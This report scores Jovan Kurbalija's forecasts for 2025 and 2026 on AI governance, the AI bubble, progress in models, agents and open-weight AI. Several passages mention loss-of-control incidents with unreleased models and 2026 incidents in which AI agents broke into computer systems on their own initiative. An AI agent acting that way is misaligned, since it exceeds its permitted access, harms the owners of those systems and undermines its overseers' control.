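Kurbalija pictures AI governance as a pyramid with hardware at the bottom, then data and knowledge, then algorithms, and uses at the top. He would mainly regulate uses. He argues that governments treated the internet this way, leaving its technical standards largely alone and regulating what people did online. He also appeals to a principle as old as Hammurabi's code, that whoever runs an activity is responsible for its risks. For example, if the army of Ruritania, an imaginary country, attacks with AI-guided drones, Ruritania is responsible under the Hague and Geneva Conventions, whatever algorithm the drones run.

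Kurbalija doubts that rules based on computing power can work, since DeepSeek built a strong model cheaply. When students ask for an AI treaty, he tells them to draft it on one page so that they have to say what it would regulate. He suggests starting from a concrete problem, such as hate speech or the protection of indigenous knowledge.

Supporters of regulating the models themselves start from cases in which nobody chose the harmful use. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited loss-of-control incidents with models that companies had not yet released, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Rules about uses are less helpful when an AI agent breaks into a system on its own initiative than when a user decides to do something, and a later penalty can't undo irreversible damage. The comparison with the internet is also weak here, because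 an AI agent can act on its own while an internet protocol only carries data.

Kurbalija's side still has good arguments. Technical thresholds go out of date, and, as Vance argued in Paris, large companies can afford compliance more easily than their rivals. The SAFE AI Act combines elements of both positions. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, even before internal use, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability rule resembles Hammurabi's principle, except that it applies to the maker as well as the user.

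Kurbalija's forecast that policy in 2025 would move towards knowledge and uses was partly right. The TAKE IT DOWN Act regulates a use of AI, but other new rules applied to models. The EU's first duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California passed a law on advanced models in September. CSIS also saw a consensus emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are rules about models.

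### Fragmentation, content and governance in 2026

In January 2026 Kurbalija forecast that the internet would stay technically whole while digital fragmentation accelerated around the United States, China and perhaps the EU. Governments were already sorting AI tools by country of origin. Digital Watch reported that Belgium barred its federal officials from using DeepSeek from 1 December 2025, as a growing number of governments had done over security concerns. A year later the dispute over chips continued. Hashim and colleagues reported that, at hearings in both houses of Congress, members questioned Jensen Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, about chips said to have reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

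Both cases fit a continuing split between US and Chinese technology, but Kurbalija did not say how to measure its speed, so it is hard to say whether fragmentation accelerated. He wrote only that Europe would "perhaps" be a third hub, which makes that part of the forecast untestable. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, governments presented a plan for digital sovereignty and companies pledged more than €12 billion. However, Digital Watch put Europe's dependence on foreign technology at over 80 per cent, which suggests it is still some way from being a third hub.

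Kurbalija expected the main conflict over content to be between European governments and US platforms. He defended Europe's right to make its own rules, asking what standing a company had to tell Germany, given its history, not to restrict Nazi material. The forecast has been right so far, but it was easy to make because the conflict was already open when he spoke. The European Commission had fined X in December, and later in January it began investigating X over sexualised images made by Grok, the platform's chatbot.

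The Next Web reported that since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come from the AI Act, so they are less relevant to disputes over posts, which mostly fall under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. They are relevant to another of Kurbalija's forecasts, that 2026 would bring many governance events and no real advance.

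He judged advances in governance by whether they helped ordinary people. He gave the example of a Serbian whose business depended on a YouTube channel. YouTube removed the channel and ignored the owner's complaints, and he said no government could help except perhaps the American or Chinese. UNDP's calendar for 2026 included the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, and the launch of an independent scientific panel on AI. These new UN bodies would not help in such a case. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can make rules or hear complaints.

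Kurbalija's forecast was partly right. It describes the UN and Congress much better than the EU or the White House, about which he was too pessimistic. The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU the right to challenge a platform's removal of their content, and the European Commission can now act against an AI model before it causes harm. The US government began to examine models before release. Congress moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor.

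### Geo-emotions and the US elections

Kurbalija's most original forecast for 2026 concerned what he calls geo-emotions. In the session transcript (Digital Watch, 2026), he cites an Ipsos survey in which 38 per cent of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, against about 80 per cent of people in China. The US technology industry, by contrast, was very enthusiastic, and the Trump administration was close to the industry and benefited from its investment. He expected this gap to be "probably not decisive, but important" in the November elections. He saw an early sign of this in Florida and California, which were resisting federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

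The public was still sceptical of AI after the vote. In December, Transformer, the newsletter of Hashim and colleagues, published a poll which found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. The newsletter also expects AI-related campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed that of the 2026 midterms, which suggests that some AI-related money was already spent on this year's races. Neither the poll nor the spending forecast shows how people voted in November.

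Democrats won back Congress, but that alone doesn't show that AI changed how anyone voted. That would take surveys asking people why they voted as they did, or a comparison of similar districts where AI did and did not become an issue. Local opposition to data centres would not settle the question either, because people can object to a large industrial site nearby and still use a chatbot every day.

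The effect on legislation is easier to see. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that a Republican and a Democratic senator were jointly pressing for a vote on their AI bill. An earlier proposal, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three main bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The states that Kurbalija had noticed in January were in a stronger position by the end of the year. Public scepticism probably contributed, but so did the summer's incidents, which he had not foreseen. His forecast was partly right, though the effect on the elections is still unknown.

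### The verdicts for 2025 and 2026

All verdicts on 2026 are provisional.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Continuity in US technology policy | Held in 2025, weakened in 2026 | Right |
| 2025 | Early repeal of Biden's AI order | Revoked on 20 January | Right |
| 2025 | Crypto council, but no reserve | Working group in January, reserve in March | Wrong |
| 2025 | Other countries may copy the TikTok demand | No date or country given | Not testable |
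| 2025 | Section 230 probably stays | Unchanged | Right |
| 2025 | US antitrust cases slow down | Meta case went to trial; overall pace unclear | Open |
| 2025 | Digital taxes strain US relations | US threats; Canada dropped its tax | Right |
| 2025 | UN cybersecurity mechanism takes shape | Agreed in July | Right |
| 2025 | WTO e-commerce talks reach a weak conclusion | Text still outside WTO rules | Wrong |
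| 2025 | IGF's role central to the WSIS review | Forum made permanent in December | Right |
| 2025 | Attention leaves extinction risk | True of the Paris summit; reversed in 2026 | Right |
| 2025 | Policy moves towards knowledge and uses | New rules for both uses and models | Partly right |
| 2026 | Fragmentation accelerates around the US and China | Disputes over Chinese AI and US chips continued; no measure of speed | Partly right |
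| 2026 | EU perhaps a third hub | "Perhaps" fits either outcome | Not testable |
| 2026 | EU and US platforms clash over content | New investigation of X | Right |
| 2026 | Many governance events, no advance | True of the UN and Congress, less so of the EU and White House | Partly right |
| 2026 | Geo-emotions important in US elections, not decisive | Sceptical voters and tougher bills; effect on seats unknown | Partly right |

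## Were they right about AI's progress and the AI bubble?

Kurbalija bases his forecasts about the AI business on the technical argument that more computing power brings ever smaller improvements and that cheap open models match expensive ones. In his view, companies therefore can't justify their huge spending on chips and data centres, and their valuations are a bubble. He developed the argument in two January talks and an article between them, and changed his conclusion along the way.

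### From DeepSeek to "too big to burst"

In the January 2025 session, according to Digital Watch's transcript, Kurbalija named a burst AI bubble as one of the year's risks. He cited the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, and argued that investment in AI companies had far outpaced their ability to make money. His new evidence was DeepSeek's V3 model, then about two weeks old. He said it beat its rivals on almost every measure and had cost $5 million to train, and that DeepSeek had used an older generation of Nvidia chips. He asked whether the huge investment in hardware still made sense.

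Investors asked the same question less than three weeks later. On 27 January, after DeepSeek released a second model, R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Kurbalija had noticed what DeepSeek meant for investment before investors did, but two of his details were inaccurate. His $5 million figure left out the earlier research and experiments and the purchase of the chips. He also thought China could still import the chips, which were H800s, a restricted version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, but the US restrictions of October 2023 had stopped that.

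Nvidia's shares recovered, and by November 2025 Kurbalija was more alarmed. Digital Watch's newsletter, which adapted his article on the subject, described the bubble as "inflating to the point of bursting" and listed five causes:

- Media hype made companies and governments afraid of missing out.
- Extra chips and data brought diminishing returns.
- Language models had logical limits that no amount of scaling would remove.
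- Organisations absorbed AI more slowly than the technology advanced.
- Open models costing a few million dollars matched others costing hundreds of millions.

The article also gave five ways the boom might end. Developers might turn to smaller and smarter systems, or governments might prop up the AI companies as they had propped up banks in 2008. Competition with China might become the excuse for public subsidies. A few giants might take over the market. Investors might move on to quantum computing or virtual worlds, leaving a mild "AI winter". According to Digital Watch's *Will the AI boom hold or collapse?*, a summary of the article, Kurbalija thought the outcome would depend more on society's choices than on technical breakthroughs. Neither version gives probabilities for the scenarios, which together cover most of what could happen.

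In January 2026, Kurbalija said the bubble was "too big to burst" because pension funds had put so much money into companies like Nvidia that a collapse could bring down the world economy. He instead expected many small bursts, with big companies absorbing small ones, which combined his rescue and monopoly scenarios. He had treated a general burst as a risk in January 2025 and an imminent danger that November, but now considered it unlikely.

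The January claim that the bubble itself will hold is harder to defend than the November scenario, in which the companies survive with state help. An industry's size gives governments a reason to rescue it, but does not stop share prices from falling. In 2008 governments rescued the largest banks, and the banks' shareholders still lost heavily.

### Had progress reached a plateau?

Kurbalija also said in January 2026 that language models had reached a plateau and that adding more Nvidia chips would not produce better answers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) had already reported in December that experts saw potential weaknesses in the foundations of the boom.

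Researchers have known for years that adding computing power to AI models brings diminishing returns. In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured how a model's "loss", its error in predicting text, falls as computing power grows. The loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so doubling the computing power cuts the loss by only about 3 per cent, and multiplying it by ten cuts it by about 11 per cent. Each further gain takes more computing power than the last, but the loss keeps falling, and a small fall can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

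Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December 2026 in reply to a similar one from OpenAI. Both curves show loss falling over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A model can therefore improve even when its loss does not fall.

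The most direct evidence against a plateau comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of the main conclusions was that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

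The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. But even the lowest estimate means that progress was slightly faster than before, which is incompatible with a plateau. Tests of publicly available models also suggest that progress did not plateau. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the improvement is becoming harder to measure.

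Kurbalija had claimed that chips were not the main source of progress and that progress had stalled. The first claim has held up quite well. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. The second claim was wrong. He judged the whole field by the part that seemed to be slowing down, as he had when he forecast a quiet 2023.

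The distinction also weakens his case against the spending. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. Companies also need chips to run the finished models. So more chips can be worth buying even if simply training a larger model would bring little benefit.

### Agents and slow organisations

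Kurbalija deliberately excluded AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, from his main technology trends for 2026. He expected "some good applications" but no revolution.

The forecast was wrong. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work. Agents were also a commercial success. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agent tasks with raising Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. Incidents involving agents pushed the US Congress towards tougher bills.

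His reasoning was better than his forecast. He argued that the value of agents depends on organisations changing how they work, which takes much longer than releasing a model. He noticed that AI companies were setting up consultancies to find out why customers weren't using the existing tools more. Surveys from 2026 support him. Gallup found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. In McKinsey's survey, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect on operating profit, no more than the year before.

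Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and its performance on open-ended tasks. This is a reason for caution about the Navier–Stokes result and METR's estimate, since both come from verifiable tasks.

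Kurbalija mistakenly applied the argument to every user. A ministry may need years to reorganise its work around agents, but a mathematician with a well-defined problem doesn't have to reorganise anything. AI companies also adapted quickly. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

### Did the bubble burst?

The failure of the plateau claim doesn't show whether AI is in a bubble, because a fast-improving technology can still be a bad investment. Azeem Azhar, an analyst whose framework Fortune (2025) described, defines a bubble as a phase in which prices and investment rise quickly and valuations far exceed what the assets can realistically earn. In a boom, earnings eventually catch up. Azhar uses five indicators: strain on the economy, strain on the industry, revenue growth, valuation levels, and funding quality.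 In November 2025 he concluded that AI was not yet in a bubble.

Kurbalija's claim that nothing could justify the investment looks weaker than it did in January, because revenue has grown very quickly since then. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Anthropic's securities filing in November reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier.

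The same filing also contains reasons for concern. Anthropic's growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, and it returned to an operating loss. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is about thirteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so it can pay only if it keeps growing for years or investors keep lending.

Kurbalija did not say what would count as a burst. A reasonable test is whether the leading AI companies lose at least half their market value, do not recover within a year, and cut their spending on data centres. DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia in January 2025 does not meet this test. The late-2026 figures show rising revenue and enormous spending plans, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be hard in a crash. His forecast that the bubble would not burst in 2026 is right so far,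 although revenue and spending are less direct evidence than share prices. This does not confirm his explanation that the bubble is too big to burst, since growing revenue may be enough to sustain the boom.

There were some small bursts. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October, and a buyer bid just over $32 million for its platform. But the company had faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, so its failure is weak evidence about AI investment in general. The purchase of Cursor, a popular coding tool, by Elon Musk's SpaceX fits the forecast better because a large company took over a successful smaller one.

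Other small companies did well. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in August, twice what OpenAI handled for outside developers at the end of March. They say competition for customers had spread beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecast that the industry would become more concentrated was therefore only partly right.

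### AI as a commodity

In January 2026, Kurbalija said that AI was becoming a commodity, a good that buyers can choose by price because one supplier's product is as useful to them as another's. He gave Apple as his example, saying it had slowed work on its own language model because thousands of others were available.

Apple did turn to an outside supplier. Four days after the talk, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. This supports Kurbalija's point that a company needn't build its own model. But Apple said it chose Google's technology because it was the most capable, which suggests that models are not a commodity, since a commodity buyer would not need to look for the best supplier.

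Prices are stronger evidence for his forecast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla considers either kind good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, but on longer tasks open models reach the level of closed ones about four months later. The forecast was therefore partly right, because AI that is a few months old is close to a commodity, but many customers still pay extra for the newest models.

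This also helps explain why cheap models haven't stopped the spending. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but they think newer Chinese models can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic rich. If open models catch up permanently, the leading companies' profits will shrink, as Kurbalija expects. As long as open models stay a few months behind, the leaders can charge for offering new capabilities first.

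### Open-weight models and AI on a phone

Kurbalija expected "open source" AI to become one of the main fields of geopolitical competition. Most of the models he meant are open-weight rather than open source. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open Language Models* that developers of open-weight models release the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, while open source also includes the training data and code. The difference affects how independent a country becomes. A ministry can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers without sending data to China, but it can't fully check what data the model was trained on.

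Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 3 December. He took each open model's score on an index of capabilities and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. The gap has not narrowed steadily since 2024. At release, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

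Kurbalija was right about open-source AI, which governments treated as strategic. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Kurbalija had also pointed to the EU's plan to use open source to become less dependent on foreign technology, and said that the French company Mistral had built its latest model with DeepSeek's methods.

Kurbalija hoped that open models would lead to what he calls bottom-up AI, small models that people and organisations control themselves. That a small language model would run on a mobile phone in 2026 was a safe prediction, because Google had already put one on its Pixel phone in December 2023. As he said, the harder question is whether a personal AI stays on its owner's device or sends what it learns to a central system.

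Kurbalija's forecast that bottom-up AI would rise was partly right. Mozilla gives examples of local control: a New Zealand broadcaster built Māori speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava diseases with a model that works offline on a phone. But these are specialised tools, and the best open models are much too large for a phone. Ergo, for example, has more than a trillion parameters. Open weights therefore do not automatically give individuals control of AI, and neither the forecast nor Mozilla's examples show how many people have switched to bottom-up AI.

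### Local knowledge and a slow start

Kurbalija wants people to control their own AI because he thinks the important contest is over knowledge. He says data is only an ingredient of knowledge. When software summarises an online meeting, it captures the participants' insights and reflections as well as their words. An organisation that uses an outside service for this may be giving away the knowledge that makes it useful.

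He also doubts that most people need the largest models. Over Christmas he analysed his own writing and found a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about thirty ways of framing an issue. He concluded that a small AI could extend his thinking well enough. The exercise doesn't prove much, because people often use AI for things they can't do themselves, such as understanding a contract in a language they don't read.

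His advice to poorer countries follows from the same idea. In 2025 he told a questioner from Ghana that African countries should keep asking for computing power but shouldn't treat it as a magic formula. He said they should strengthen universities and preserve oral knowledge and local philosophies such as Ubuntu. In 2026 he went further and called a slow entry into AI a possible blessing, because latecomers could invest in schools, skills and open platforms instead of expensive hardware.

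Raschka's figures support part of this. If a free model matches the best paid ones within three to six months, a small country loses little by not training its own. But Kurbalija's argument that organisations adapt slowly is a reason to start early. If schools and ministries need years to adapt, a country that starts late will also benefit late. The two ideas are consistent only if "slow" applies to buying hardware and training large models, while work on skills starts at once.

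Internet access matters too, and Digital Watch reported in November 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline, mostly in low- and middle-income countries. Local knowledge also needs legal protection, since anything a country publishes openly can end up in a large company's training data. The Māori licence is one answer to that problem, and it is more specific than anything in the forecasts. This is advice rather than a prediction, so this report does not rate it as right or wrong.

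### Connections as back doors

Kurbalija's main security warning for 2026 concerned APIs, the interfaces through which one program uses another. Organisations have connected millions of their tools to AI services through APIs, and he called each connection a potential back door for attackers. By his rough count, Diplo alone had close to 500. He also worried about what would happen if someone cut many connections at once.

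An earlier incident supports Kurbalija's warning. In August 2025, according to Google's security researchers, attackers stole data from hundreds of organisations by misusing the connections between Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, and its customers' other software. The case was widely reported, so Kurbalija was wrong to claim five months later that the danger was "completely under the radar".

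Digital Watch's November 2025 newsletter reports that an error at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, temporarily took ChatGPT and X offline. This failure is closer to his second worry. No attacker was involved, which suggests that depending on a few suppliers is a problem even without sabotage. The 2026 incidents were different again because AI agents themselves broke into computer systems.

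The warning was sound, but it cannot be scored as a forecast because Kurbalija spoke of "potential" back doors and did not predict that attacks through them would become more frequent or more damaging in 2026.

### The verdicts on technology and the economy

As before, the verdicts on 2026 are provisional.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Risk that the AI bubble bursts | Nvidia fell sharply in January and recovered; no likelihood given | Not testable |
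| 2026 | Language models reach a plateau | Progress continued and probably sped up | Wrong |
| 2026 | Agents are not the critical development | Major results in mathematics and business, though most offices adapted slowly | Wrong |
| 2026 | AI bubble does not burst | Revenue and spending still rising | Right |
| 2026 | Small bursts concentrate the industry | Some failures and takeovers, but new competitors too | Partly right |
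| 2026 | AI becomes a commodity | True of slightly older models, not the newest | Partly right |
| 2026 | Small language models run on phones | Already possible in 2023 | Right |
| 2026 | Bottom-up AI rises | Local projects exist; extent unknown | Partly right |
| 2026 | Open models become a field of rivalry | China leads the US; Washington debated a ban | Right |
| 2026 | Connections to AI are potential back doors | Real danger, but no event predicted | Not testable |
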